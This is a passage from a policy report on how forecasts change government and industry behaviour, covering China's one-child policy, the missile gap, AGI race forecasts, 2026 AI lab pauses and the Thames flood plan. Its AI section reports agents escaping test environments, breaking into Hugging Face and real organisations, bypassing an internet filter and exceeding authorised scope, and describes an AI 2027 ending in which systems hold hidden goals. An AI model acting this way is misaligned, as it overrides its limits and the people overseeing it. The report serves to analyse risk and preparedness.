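China's leaders also feared a danger that was partly real. In the 1960s, Chinese women had more than six children each on average, and by the late 1970s those children were reaching childbearing age. The number of births could therefore rise even if each woman had fewer children.

However, the birth rate was already falling fast. From the early 1970s, the government pressed couples to marry later, space their children and have no more than two. *From Birth Control to Pronatalism* (Guo, Yi and Zhang, 2026), a review of the research, reports that fertility fell from about six children per woman in 1970 to fewer than three in 1978. Economists attribute between 30% and 50% of that fall to the campaign and the rest to social and economic change.

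Song Jian, a missile scientist, proposed something much stricter. He had trained in the Soviet Union in cybernetics, the control of machine systems, and UCI School of Social Sciences' *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010) notes that his patron was Qian Xuesen, Mao Zedong's trusted science adviser. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh traces Song's influence in *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005). He adapted the work of the Club of Rome, a group known for computer models in which economic growth exhausts the planet's resources, and combined it with the mathematics of missile control. An engineer who knows a missile's position and speed can calculate where it will go, then work back from the target to find how to steer it. Song treated the population in the same way:

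1. Start with the number of people of each age.
2. For each year, make everyone a year older, subtract the deaths, and add the births that a chosen fertility rate would produce.
3. Repeat this for a century, using several different fertility rates.
4. Choose a target population and find the fertility rate that leads to it.

In 1979, Song and a colleague presented six such scenarios at a national conference in Chengdu. In one, if women went on having three children each, China would have more than 3 billion people by 2050. Song's group set an ideal population of 650 to 700 million for a century later, well below the nearly one billion China already had. To reach that number, most couples would have to stop at one child for decades.

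The first two steps are ordinary demography. The trouble came from the fertility rates and the target, which could not be derived mathematically. Suppose each generation replaces itself at 2.1 children per woman. At three children per woman, each generation is 3/2.1, or about 1.43, times as large as the one before, so the fifth generation is about four times as large as the first. At 1.5 children, the fifth is about a quarter as large as the first. The same equations give results that differ sixteenfold, depending on how many children parents decide to have. The most alarming scenario assumed that the fertility rate, which had halved in eight years, would stay constant for a century.

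Song's scenarios were conditional forecasts, which policymakers usually need, but they were conditional on fertility rates rather than policies. They projected what would happen if couples had one child, but did not cover how officials would make couples stop at one, how much further fertility would fall without force, or what a strict limit would do to families.

### Why the other experts lost

Greenhalgh told Marketplace (2010) that Song used the missile formulas unchanged and replaced only the inputs, although China had no reliable population data at the time. One critic, Liang Zhongtang, argued unsuccessfully in key meetings that many rural families would find it unthinkable to have only one child. Defence scientists had enormous prestige in China, and Song had computer projections, while the social scientists offered cautious arguments in words. They had reason to be cautious, because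 in 1960 the economist Ma Yinchu had lost the presidency of Peking University after arguing for birth control against Mao's wishes.

In *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One‐Child Policy* (2003), Greenhalgh concludes that the policy's core ideas came from Western science, not from communist doctrine. She may give Song too much credit. Local governments were already rewarding couples who stopped at one child in 1978, before the Chengdu conference, and Guo and colleagues describe the policy mainly as a response to the approaching wave of young parents. The projections probably mattered most in turning a preference for one child into a nearly universal rule, because they made the rule look like the only solution. The Communist Party announced the rule in an open letter on 25 September 1980.

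### What the policy did

Demographers disagree about how many births China's one-child policy prevented, because nobody could observe how many children couples would have had without it. Daniel Goodkind has credited the policy with making the country's population 400 million smaller, a figure that others reject. Assuming roughly 20 million births a year for 35 years, or 700 million in all, the policy prevented 70 million births if couples would otherwise have had 10% more children, and 350 million if they would have had 50% more. Fertility had already fallen before 1980, which makes the larger figures harder to believe, although enforcement clearly had some effect. One study that Guo and colleagues cite attributes nearly half of the further fall in the 1990s to a rule that denied promotion to officials who missed their birth targets.

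The policy's harm is easier to document. Officials fined parents for extra children and forced many women to have abortions or sterilisations. Because many families wanted a son, some used abortion to avoid having a daughter, and boys came to outnumber girls by a wide margin. When those boys grew up, many could not find wives, and parents saved heavily to buy homes that would help their sons marry. Some people benefited, since parents with one child could spend more on its education, and more women took white-collar jobs. But adults who grew up as only children under the policy are more often psychologically distressed and want few children themselves.

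### Thirty-five years to reverse

The open letter suggested that China could adopt a different policy in about thirty years. It tied the change to a date rather than a measurable condition, and evidence that fertility had fallen far enough began to appear after barely ten years. In the table, fertility is the average number of children per woman, and a rate of about 2.1 keeps a population stable.

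| Date | Evidence or advice | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–92 | Surveys put fertility at 1.65, then 1.52 | Scholars blamed hidden births |
| 2000 | An expert report put it at about 1.8 in the 1990s and warned of a rebound | The limit became national law in 2002 |
| 2004 | The demographer Zhigang Guo argued that it had fallen below 1.5 by the late 1990s | Most demographers disagreed |
| 2007 | A government research group recommended a rate of 1.8 for thirty years | The limit stayed |
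| 2011 | A new census again showed very low fertility | In November 2013, couples in which one partner was an only child could have two |
| 2014–15 | Far fewer births followed than planners expected | In October 2015, the government announced a two-child limit for everyone |

The policy had made the birth counts needed to judge it less reliable. Parents could avoid fines by hiding children, and officials risked losing promotion if they found them. Experts could therefore blame each low count on hidden births. Some births really were hidden, but demographers who later re-estimated the figures found that Zhigang Guo had been right. They concluded that China should have started allowing two children around 2000.

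A second mistaken forecast delayed the reversal further. A team led by the demographer Zhenwu Zhai estimated that if every couple had been free to have two children in 2012, annual births would have peaked at 49.95 million. Other scholars expected far fewer, but the government acted cautiously in 2013, extending permission for a second child to only about 12% as many couples as a general two-child policy would have covered. When it later allowed every couple a second child, births rose from 16.5 million in 2015 to about 18 million in each of the next two years. They then fell to fewer than 8 million in 2025, even though the government had raised the limit to three in 2021 and begun to pay parents.

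### Why one mistake lasted so much longer

The two forecasts had similar faults. The swine flu experts relied on a theory that pandemics recur at regular intervals, which they had tested against only two or three pandemics, and China's leaders relied on one family of projections. Neither government published a probability, so there was no figure to revise when new evidence arrived. The people who assessed the danger also had a stake in the conclusion. Sencer had committed the CDC's reputation to his recommendation, and in 1998 the agency that enforced China's birth limits organised the expert review of whether to keep them.

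Americans could still stop the vaccination campaign quickly, for reasons that had little to do with the forecast. Each person had to consent to an injection, and officials could not honestly ask for consent while they were measuring a new risk. A monitoring system was in place to detect side effects, reporters were free to publicise them, and the harm appeared within weeks. In China, the harm took a generation to appear in full, critics had little power, and a bureaucracy depended on the targets.

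Ending these policies did not undo the damage in either country. The vaccine had already paralysed some people, and lifting the one-child limit did not replace the births it had prevented. Governments should therefore require much stronger evidence for a measure whose effects will continue after it ends. If the ships stay, the canal government can discard an unused register of incomes, as the United States could have discarded unused vaccine.

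### The record of doing nothing

Waiting until a danger is certain can leave governments too little time to protect people. American officials had tried to get vaccine to people before the pandemics of 1957 and 1968 and had largely failed, a record that Neustadt and Fineberg call "quite dismal". Those pandemics killed about 70,000 and 34,000 Americans. Earlier vaccine would have saved some of them, and Sencer's colleagues had spent years trying to do better next time. In 1976 they could have ordered the eggs, grown the vaccine and planned the clinics, then waited to inject anyone until the virus reappeared.

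The Chinese government had earlier failed to act on population growth. When Ma Yinchu recommended contraception and later marriage in 1957, it responded with a political campaign against him. Fertility reached 7.5 children per woman in 1963, when nearly 30 million babies were born. They belonged to a generation so large that the leadership worried in 1979 about how many children it would have. If the government had offered contraception widely when Ma proposed it, that generation would probably have been smaller and Song's projections less alarming.

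## How forecasts have changed arms races and AI development

Unlike a memorandum about swine flu, which could not make the virus spread from Fort Dix, a forecast about a rival country can change what it predicts, because both countries may build more or fewer weapons after hearing it. The best-documented case is the "missile gap", an American forecast of the late 1950s that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States.

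### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, and that autumn it launched the first two satellites. American intelligence agencies then estimated that the Soviet missile programme had an extremely high priority and might already be a crash effort. A CIA history (1975) dates the "missile gap" controversy from that estimate. The fear was that by about 1961 the Soviet Union would have hundreds of missiles while the United States still relied mainly on bombers, which a surprise attack could destroy on the ground.

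The table shows how the forecast shrank. The first three rows come from the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), which contains a 1968 review by Howard Stoertz, an agency officer. The last row comes from the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, a panel of historians and a former intelligence officer.

| Date of the figure | Soviet ICBMs | For what date |
|---|---|---|
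| December 1957 | Up to 500 | Mid-1960 to mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 launchers | Mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers | September 1961 |
| Historians' count | 4 | 1961 |

Accounts of the first figure differ. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* attributes the 500 to the Air Force and says the CIA projected 100 by 1960. It also says that until January 1960 the official figures estimated how many missiles the Soviets could deploy, and that politicians compared this with how many the United States planned to deploy. If two countries could each deploy 500 missiles but each planned to deploy 50, that comparison would show each country 450 behind the other.

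The estimators had almost no evidence about Soviet missile deployment, but they reasoned that this did not prove the missiles weren't there. In a briefing note of February 1961, the senior CIA analyst Sherman Kent admitted that the estimators would have preferred to give no numbers, but felt that so grave a threat left them no choice. Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few of their clumsy first missiles and wait for a better model. Nikita Khrushchev hid this by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, and he told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than what Americans believed.

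The estimates were secret, but their contents got out. The Air Force leaked its own high figures. When the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, refused to tell senators what the 1960 estimate contained, Senator Stuart Symington asked him to divide 36 by 12. A newspaper reported the next day that the CIA had conceded a three-to-one Soviet lead. The Soviets also had a source, an American colonel with access to the estimates. Khrushchev could therefore plan his bluff knowing what American analysts thought.

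### How much of the build-up came from the forecast?

Before the satellites, President Dwight Eisenhower thought that 20 to 40 long-range missiles would be enough. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and his first defence plan tripled the rate of building Polaris missile submarines and doubled the production capacity for Minuteman, a new intercontinental ballistic missile. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers and another 656 missile launchers on submarines, according to McNamara's *Mutual Deterrence* speech (1967).

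Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, discovered within about a month of taking office that there was no missile gap. In the WGBH interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, he recalled that the United States had about 6,000 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union about 300. He ordered the missiles anyway. In September 1961, the intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. A memorandum from Major Smith to General Taylor, dated 21 October 1961, records McNamara's request for 100 more Minutemen in hardened silos, 50 mobile ones and six Polaris submarines.

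McNamara said he had to guess the Soviet force of the late 1960s because a missile ordered in 1962 would take five to seven years to reach service. The general in charge of American bombers and missiles wanted 10,000 Minutemen, and the head of the Air Force wanted 3,000. Carl Kaysen, on the White House staff, thought about 400 would do. McNamara suspected that Kaysen had planned for the most probable Soviet force, while he himself had planned for the "most probable worst case". If so, roughly 600 of the 1,000 missiles were insurance against underestimating the Soviet force. But this was a new forecast, and it would have been uncertain even if nobody had ever mentioned a missile gap.

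The build-up also had other causes. Congress pressed McNamara to buy more, and he later thought he had exaggerated how much destruction it would take to deter the Soviets. One Pentagon adviser said 1,000 was chosen because it was a round number. Desmond Ball's *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), according to its UC Press page, criticises the official justification and traces the build-up to Eisenhower's existing programmes, the politics of the missile gap and bargaining among officials. Stoertz concluded that the estimates contributed to the crisis "but they did not cause it", because the satellites had alarmed both estimators and politicians. The CIA had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible.

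None of these accounts includes an estimate of what share of the missiles was built because of the forecast, and the records probably don't allow one. The forecast seems to have sped up the decisions of early 1961 and made it politically hard to stop at a few hundred missiles. Kennedy asked why he had to buy so many. The historian Tim Naftali told an audience at the JFK Library that the reason was political, since nobody wanted to risk being behind in four years if the Soviets started a major programme. So correcting the forecast did not reverse the buildup it had helped start, though a large missile force was likely even without the forecast.

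### Did American missiles lead to Soviet ones?

On the same panel, the journalist Fred Kaplan said that the 1,000 missiles may have spurred the Soviet Union to match them, although others think it would have done so anyway. If the missiles did spur the Soviet buildup, then the false forecast of a large Soviet force contributed to it.

The estimators had expected a reaction like this. In an earlier *National Intelligence Estimate*, they wrote that Soviet plans after 1961 would depend substantially on what the United States built. They called their figures "highly tentative" and declined to project beyond 1963. The *National Intelligence Estimate* of 21 September 1961 made a similar point about the growing number of hardened American silos. The official forecasts depended partly on American policy, but the public debate was about the forecast totals.

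A simplified example shows how planning for a bad case can enlarge both sides' forces. Suppose each country wants 200 missiles to survive an attack, and each enemy missile would destroy half a missile on average. A country facing *x* missiles therefore needs 200 + 0.5*x*. If both sides know each other's numbers, they settle at 400 each. If each assumes that the other has 50% more than it does, each builds 200 + 0.75*x*, and they settle at 800. Each side then sees twice as many enemy missiles as it would have if neither had overestimated, which makes overestimating look wise. If each assumes that the other has double its real number, each builds 200 + *x*, and both totals keep growing.

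Publishing the truth may also have raised tensions. In October 1961 the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced in a speech that the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union. The historian Naftali, who has studied Soviet records, believes that Khrushchev felt exposed and tried to frighten the Americans by other means, which led to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Khrushchev had other reasons to send missiles to Cuba, but if Naftali is right, an accurate forecast does not always calm people.

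### Forecasts of a decisive lead in AI

Some forecasters expect that the first country to build AGI could gain a lasting advantage over all others. A government that believes this has a reason to race, and its rival can then cite that government's efforts as a reason to race too.

In 2025 Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American research organisation, described the national security problems that AGI could raise, but did not predict when it would arrive. Mitre said in a RAND interview that a crash programme like the Manhattan Project makes sense if the only aim is an American lead, but that it might also spur China to race. A moratorium would reduce the chance of losing control of an AI system, though it could let China or another country get ahead.

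David Frelinger and Karl Mueller took the argument further in an April 2026 paper and explained it on a RAND podcast (2026). They loosely define AGI as AI that is at least as good as people at a fairly wide range of tasks and can do much of the work of improving itself. They worry less about AGI itself than about the years before it, when the United States and China each act on their expectations of the other. Frelinger spoke of "self-induced fears" that could lead either side to misread the other's plans. Their "AGI Rideout" strategy would have the United States put more effort into resilience, adaptation and avoiding a ruinous war with China, and less into winning at any cost.

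The name comes from nuclear strategy. In the 1950s each side feared that a surprise attack could disarm it, which gave its leaders a reason to fire first in a crisis. By the late 1960s enough weapons could survive, or "ride out", an attack that leaders could wait instead of firing first. McNamara saw the benefit early. When a journalist asked him about reports that the Soviets were hardening their missile sites, he answered "thank God", because a less vulnerable enemy would be less tempted to strike first.

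In the missile example, suppose silos are hardened so that each enemy missile destroys only a fifth of a missile on average. If both sides still overestimate each other by half, they settle at about 290 missiles each instead of 800. Resilience therefore reduces the harm from mistaken forecasts, which is the best argument for Rideout, but Frelinger and Mueller offer no AI equivalent as specific as a concrete silo. And if AGI gave its first owner control over everyone else, resilience might not be enough.

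Defenders of racing reject the idea that the United States has more to fear from moving fast than from falling behind. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, called a slowdown "unilateral disarmament" on 23 September 2026. President Donald Trump has said that failing to win in AI would leave the country in a very bad position.

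The two sides differ over whether China would speed up in response to racing. Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a lead would be decisive, and losing to a rival with that advantage would do 100 units of harm. Racing adds four percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would do 200 units of harm, which is an expected harm of 8. If China is already going as fast as it can, racing raises the chance of finishing first by 50 points. That prevents an expected harm of 0.2 × 0.5 × 100, or 10, so racing is just worthwhile. If China speeds up in response, and racing raises the chance of finishing first by only 20 points, the benefit falls to 4 and racing is a mistake.

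A lot depends on whether China's effort responds to America's. Neither RAND nor the Pentagon has published evidence that settles this. Historians still disagree about the same question for the Soviet Union, despite having had decades to study it and access to some of the Soviet leadership's records.

### *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 to warn people about such a race. Inference Magazine's review, also titled *AI 2027*, summarises the plot. By June 2027 human researchers no longer contribute to AI progress, and by September AI has taken over all AI research. The United States and China each nationalise their efforts and lock down their laboratories. A whistleblower tells the public what is happening.

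The scenario then splits into two endings, both described in an interview with Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. In one, people put AI systems in charge and only then discover that the systems have goals of their own. In the other, researchers solve that problem, but a small committee of executives and officials ends up controlling the AI and so almost everything else.

Kokotajlo distinguishes this kind of work from fiction. In Sun's interview, *daniel kokotaljo*, he described his approach as a timeline that starts in the present and gives dates to events, rather than a story about somebody's day in 2035. In a footnote, *AI 2027* denies mixing prediction with recommendation to make its scenario come true, and adds that "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass". Its writers wanted what this report calls a self-defeating forecast.

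Vice President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat in an interview that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and worried that China might not pause too.

The blogger se gyges, in *se gyges response to ai 2027*, takes this exchange as a sign that the scenario backfired. On this view, readers treat the scenario as a recommendation and worry more about competition with China than about unsafe AI. Besides pointing to the footnote, defenders reply that getting a vice president to treat a pause as even conceivable is a remarkable result for one piece of writing. They add that Washington had seen most new technologies as a contest with China for a decade before *AI 2027* appeared.

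The interview is weak evidence for either side. It shows that Vance knew of the scenario, but there is no record of what he thought about a pause before he read it, and nobody has linked a government decision to the scenario. The charge does identify a real weakness in this kind of warning. *AI 2027* claims that a race is coming and that it will end badly. Whatever the authors hoped, a reader who accepts only the first claim has a reason to develop AI faster.

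### Who paused, and after what

Forecasts of danger should instead slow development, and the journalists Sanger and Volz report that many people inside the AI industry asked for a slower pace in 2026. After AI agents from OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, more than 1,300 computer scientists called for the industry to slow down. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of professing deep concern while speeding ahead. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the risk of mass extinction within ten years above 10%.

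On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him. But David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, called Coxon's warnings part of a media operation designed to scare people into regulation.

Several activities stopped in August and September. OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The table adds later measures from press reports and lists the event that preceded each pause or measure.

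| Announced or reported in 2026 | What stopped | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI's internal work on its unreleased model Astra, where it fell short of tighter controls | OpenAI could not rule out that Astra would reach its "critical" level of hacking ability |
| 18 August | One kind of OpenAI training for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | The July attack on Hugging Face |
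| 31 August | Anthropic's outside hacking tests, and its riskier training environments for several weeks | Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests |
| By 25 September | All other training, evaluation and tool use with OpenAI's most capable models | An agent got past an internet filter on 20 September |
| 28 September | OpenAI's planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests |

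Only the first of these followed something like a forecast, a judgement about a model that already existed, and it also came within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face. The other four followed incidents or test results. Amodei's essay relied much more on predictions of where AI was heading. It led Anthropic to promise to admit outside evaluators, and Altman promised to do the same. Neither company is known to have stopped any training because of the essay.

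Even the link between pauses and incidents is partly guesswork. The Press Trust of India reported that the filter incident triggered OpenAI's September pause (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026), but the Associated Press connected the pause with agents that had probed government websites over the summer. A company may also pause for reasons it does not announce, such as fear of lawsuits or a wish to reassure customers.

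Earlier warnings may still have contributed to the August pauses by shaping how people understood the incident, much as the homeland security commission's plan shaped what Congress did after an attack. An engineer who has spent years reading that AI agents might escape their controls will probably take the first escape more seriously than one who has never heard the idea. But this is conjecture for now, because nobody outside the companies has seen how they reached their decisions.

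### Money, staff and interest rates

A forecast of AGI can also make AGI more likely by attracting money and engineers, as in the earlier example of a technology with two self-consistent forecasts. A company that has not yet built AGI has to raise money partly on the expectation that it will, so it has a strong motive to persuade others that it will. Forecasts can drive staff away too. Kokotajlo, for example, left OpenAI over safety concerns.

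Rising investment is weak evidence of this effect because AI companies also sell products that work. An investor might buy shares in a chip maker after seeing what this year's models can do, without believing in AGI. Economists have therefore looked at interest rates, which should respond to expectations about the whole economy.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made the best-known version of this argument in a 2024 working paper, *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, and neither do people who expect to be dead. Borrowers then have to offer more to attract savings. In a standard model, the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, is roughly

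*r* = *ρ* + *m* + *θg*,

where *ρ* is people's impatience, *m* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is expected growth, and *θ* measures how quickly extra income loses its value to people as they get richer. With *ρ* at 1%, *θ* at 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. If people expect growth of 10%, it rises to 11%. It also rises to 11% if growth stays at 2% and they expect an 8% chance of extinction each year.

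High real interest rates could therefore mean that investors expect either rapid growth or catastrophe, while low rates suggest that they expect neither. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) combines this reasoning with the prices of assets whose value AGI would change to argue that investors did not expect AGI soon. Chow and his colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the low rates of the early 2020s. They also found across countries that long-term real rates are higher when expected growth is higher.

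A later model, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), implies even larger effects. In it, the share of AI labour a household controls depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, so households compete to be rich beforehand. Under the model's main assumptions, one-year interest rates rise from about 3% to between 10% and 16% before any AGI exists. No such rise is evident, so either most savers do not hold the beliefs in the model, or they do not act on them as it assumes.

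In a more direct test in 2025, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined American bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. Yields should have risen if the releases had convinced investors that explosive growth or extinction was closer. The simplest reading is that investors became slightly less worried about extreme outcomes, or expected slightly slower growth.

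These tests are better at ruling out confident forecasts than moderate ones. Hubinger's 10% chance of extinction over ten years is about 1% a year, which would add only one percentage point to the interest rate in the formula. A change in government borrowing or central bank policy could easily hide an increase that small. The tests also use data from before the incidents of 2026, and investors may think differently now.

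If investors came to believe forecasts of AGI, they would put more money into AI companies, which would speed up development. But interest rates would also rise, which would slow development somewhat by making data centres more expensive to finance.

### Separating forecasts from capabilities

The evidence that forecasts have changed AI development is suggestive at best. Officials have read the forecasts and staff have resigned over them, but the clearest changes in developers' behaviour came after incidents, and bond markets had shown little sign that investors believed the forecasts. The evidence that a forecast changed an arms race is stronger for the missile gap, because historians have the estimates, the budgets and some of the Soviet discussions, but they still can't say how many missiles would have existed without the forecast.

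The effect of forecasts on AI development is hard to isolate, mainly because forecasts and capabilities usually change together. A new model does well in tests, forecasters bring their dates forward, and investors spend more, all within a few weeks. The new forecasts might have caused the extra spending, or the model might have caused both.

Researchers could separate the effects of forecasts from the effects of the technology itself by looking for forecasts that changed when the technology did not. Surveys of AI researchers are published on dates that have little to do with model releases, and a large shift in the results would be news even in a month with no major releases. If investment plans, job applications or bond yields moved in the following days, the forecast would be the more likely cause. The response to a correction would be even better evidence, because forecasters who found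 an error in their method might move their dates by five years without any change in the technology.

Researchers could go further with an experiment, showing randomly chosen investors or officials different genuine published forecasts and comparing how they divide a real budget. Governments and companies could also keep dated records of their plans before receiving a forecast and any changes they made afterwards. For the race between the United States and China, researchers would need such records from both countries. For the missile gap, Naftali relied on Soviet documents that became available only about forty years later.

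## Plans tied to observed signals instead of dates

A government can prepare for an event without knowing when it will come. It can decide now what it would do, get as much ready as it can afford, and act when an agreed sign appears. Aid agencies on the Jamuna did this with a few days' notice. Plans that span decades face deep uncertainty, where experts cannot agree on the model or the probabilities. Since the early 2000s planners have developed two main methods for this, and London's flood defences depend on one of them.

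### Looking for where a plan fails

Robust decision making leaves probabilities until last, unlike the cost-loss rule, which starts with one. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes described the method in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a RAND report. Analysts run a proposed policy through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, changing their assumptions about whatever they don't know. They look for what the failures have in common, change the policy to deal with it, and run the model again.

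The canal country's tax reform takes eight years, the last three of which are the phase-in. Engineers estimate that dredging at the rival port would give five years' warning. For different lengths of warning, the table shows how many years the country would spend with neither its tolls nor a full tax, assuming that the ships stay for at least another eight years.

| Warning from the dredging | Reform now | Start when dredging begins | Prepare now, phase in when dredging begins |
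|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 years | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 years | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| None | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Ships never leave | 0, but nobody needed the tax | 0 | 0 |

Preparing now fails only if the dredging gives less than three years' warning. Ministers can therefore look for an earlier sign, such as orders for ice-strengthened ships, or for a way to phase the tax in faster. A real analysis would vary many factors at once and use software to search for the combinations that make a policy fail.

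The government needs a probability only at this point, and a rough one is enough. Suppose the reform costs 1 billion, including 0.2 billion for preparation, and each year without revenue costs 5 billion. If the ships stay, a government that reformed at once has spent 0.8 billion more than one that only prepared. Analysts call this difference regret, which is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice for what actually happened. If the ships leave without warning, the government that only prepared loses 15 billion. The commission thinks there is a 90% chance that the ships will stay. If we ignore departures with a year or two of warning, immediate reform is better when the chance of a departure without warning exceeds 0.9 × 0.8 / 15, or 4.8%. The commission's estimate leaves a 10% chance of any departure, so ministers have to judge whether about half of that risk is of a departure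 without warning.

The method can reveal a failure only if someone included its cause in the model. British planners could have simulated ten thousand influenza pandemics, mild and severe, without discovering that they lacked a national contact-tracing system.

### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

The other method, adaptive pathways, arranges measures in a sequence. Each measure works up to some limit, such as a water level. Planners work out in advance what could replace it at that limit and how early they would have to start on the replacement. They also try to avoid early steps that would rule out later ones.

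The Thames Barrier is a row of gates that operators close to protect London from storm tides. In 2012 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published a plan with several possible pathways and a framework for switching between them, as described in its monitoring review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021). According to the agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, the plan benefits 1.42 million people and covers £321 billion of residential property.

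*An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) sets out the thresholds in the 2012 plan. The agency must finish each set of works before conditions reach its threshold. An "extreme level" here is a water level, measured from the standard British reference height, that has a 0.1% chance of occurring in any year.

| Threshold | Work to finish first |
|---|---|
| The barrier closes 50 times a year on average | Raise the defences upstream by 0.5 metres, and later by another 0.5 |
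| The extreme level at Southend, near the river's mouth, passes 5.24 metres | Raise the defences downstream by 0.3 or 0.6 metres |
| The extreme level at the barrier passes 6.5 metres | Complete the long-term option for the barrier, and raise the downstream defences by another 1 to 1.5 metres |

The 2012 plan had four long-term options. The agency could raise the existing barrier, or extend its life by letting storm tides spill into storage areas at four sites. It could also build a new barrier, possibly further downstream, or one with locks and a second set of gates that could close as often as necessary. All four began with the same maintenance and first round of higher walls, so the agency could start work without choosing between them.

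The Environment Agency has to choose an option by 2040, and its *What needs to be done across the estuary* calls for that option to be in place by 2070, which leaves thirty years to build it. The agency therefore has to choose well before the water reaches 6.5 metres, and how long before depends on how fast the sea is rising. *Stop Press* (Hatchwell, 2021), a local summary of the monitoring review, gives the average rise in the estuary since 1990 as 3.6 mm a year. It also gives a projected rise of 1.15 metres at Southend by 2100, which would require an average of at least 13 mm a year from now on.

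If extreme levels rise as fast as the average, thirty years at 3.6 mm a year adds 11 cm, so the agency must choose by the time the extreme level reaches 6.39 metres. At 13 mm a year, it must choose by 6.11 metres. If the option took only ten years to build, those levels would be 6.46 and 6.37 metres. A plan tied to water levels therefore still needs a forecast, but only for the time the works take to build, and errors in that forecast matter less when the build time is shorter. The thresholds are also partly forecasts, because the agency has to estimate the height of a one-in-a-thousand-year tide.

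The agency checks its indicators every five years and updates the plan at least every ten. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* describes the first full update, which brought forward the deadline for raising the upstream defences by fifteen years, to 2050, and moved the decision on the barrier from 2050 to 2040. All the long-term options stayed open, and the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* now lists seven.

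On 6 August 2026 the agency added a summary of its fifteen-year monitoring review to its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* page. Eleven days later, RIA Novosti's *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that London would need a new barrier twenty years earlier than planned. 72news.ru's *Лондон решил досрочно возвести новую дамбу от наводнений* gives the new dates as 2050 to 2060 and attributes the change to heavy use, which has worn the gates and hindered repairs.

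These are second-hand accounts of what anonymous officials said, so they need confirmation. If they are right, the schedule no longer leaves the thirty years allowed. With that allowance, the agency would have to choose a barrier by 2030 if London needs it in 2060, and should have chosen one by 2020 if London needs it in 2050. The agency could still build faster, and it has said it might decide before 2040.

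The Thames record is good evidence that planners can bring their own deadlines forward when observations worsen, which China's birth planners failed to do. It does not yet show that the works will be ready in time. The IET's *Funding gap in crucial plan to protect London from flooding* puts the cost at £16 billion. UK Climate Risk's *TE2100 Advisory Group* records that the plan's advisory group asked ministers for long-term funding and a legal footing in spatial planning. If nobody pays to keep an option open, it may not be available when the agency wants it.

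### If-then commitments

AI developers have also adopted triggers through if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated measure if a stated condition is met. For example, a company might promise to withhold its model's ability to break into well-defended networks from the public if tests show the model can do this unaided. The company doesn't have to predict when this will happen, but it does have to keep testing.

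Holden Karnofsky proposed the idea in 2024 for governments as well as companies, but developers took it up first. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that a developer's threshold triggers only the developer's own measures. If a model escapes to rented computers, the developer can't compel their owner to switch them off, and a government can do so only if it has already decided which agency has that power.

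Others have proposed triggers for governments. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, recommended that American emergency plans name the "red lines" that would activate them, and that officials rehearse the response. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes that wherever public bodies use AI, certain capabilities or patterns of incidents should automatically trigger stricter access, independent review or suspension. Neither proposal is supported by evidence from use, and Xavier says his framework is untested.

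### Planning by capability

A trigger is useful only if the government can carry out the response. Defence planners therefore use capability-based planning. They ask what they would need to be able to do in each of many scenarios, then build the abilities they would need most often or could least do without.

Mengesha and colleagues tried this for AI in August 2026. They chose four kinds of crisis: loss of control over an AI system, concentration of power, and biological and cyber crises involving AI. For each kind they picked three yes-or-no questions, such as whether somebody intended the harm, and looked for scenarios to fit every combination of answers. They wanted to avoid a lopsided set like the fifteen scenarios that once shaped American emergency planning, twelve of which concerned terrorism.

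The team then asked whether each government ability would help in each scenario, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. All but one of the abilities they rated needed advance preparation. In some loss-of-control scenarios, twelve of the thirteen abilities had no substitute, so a government with most of them might still fail.

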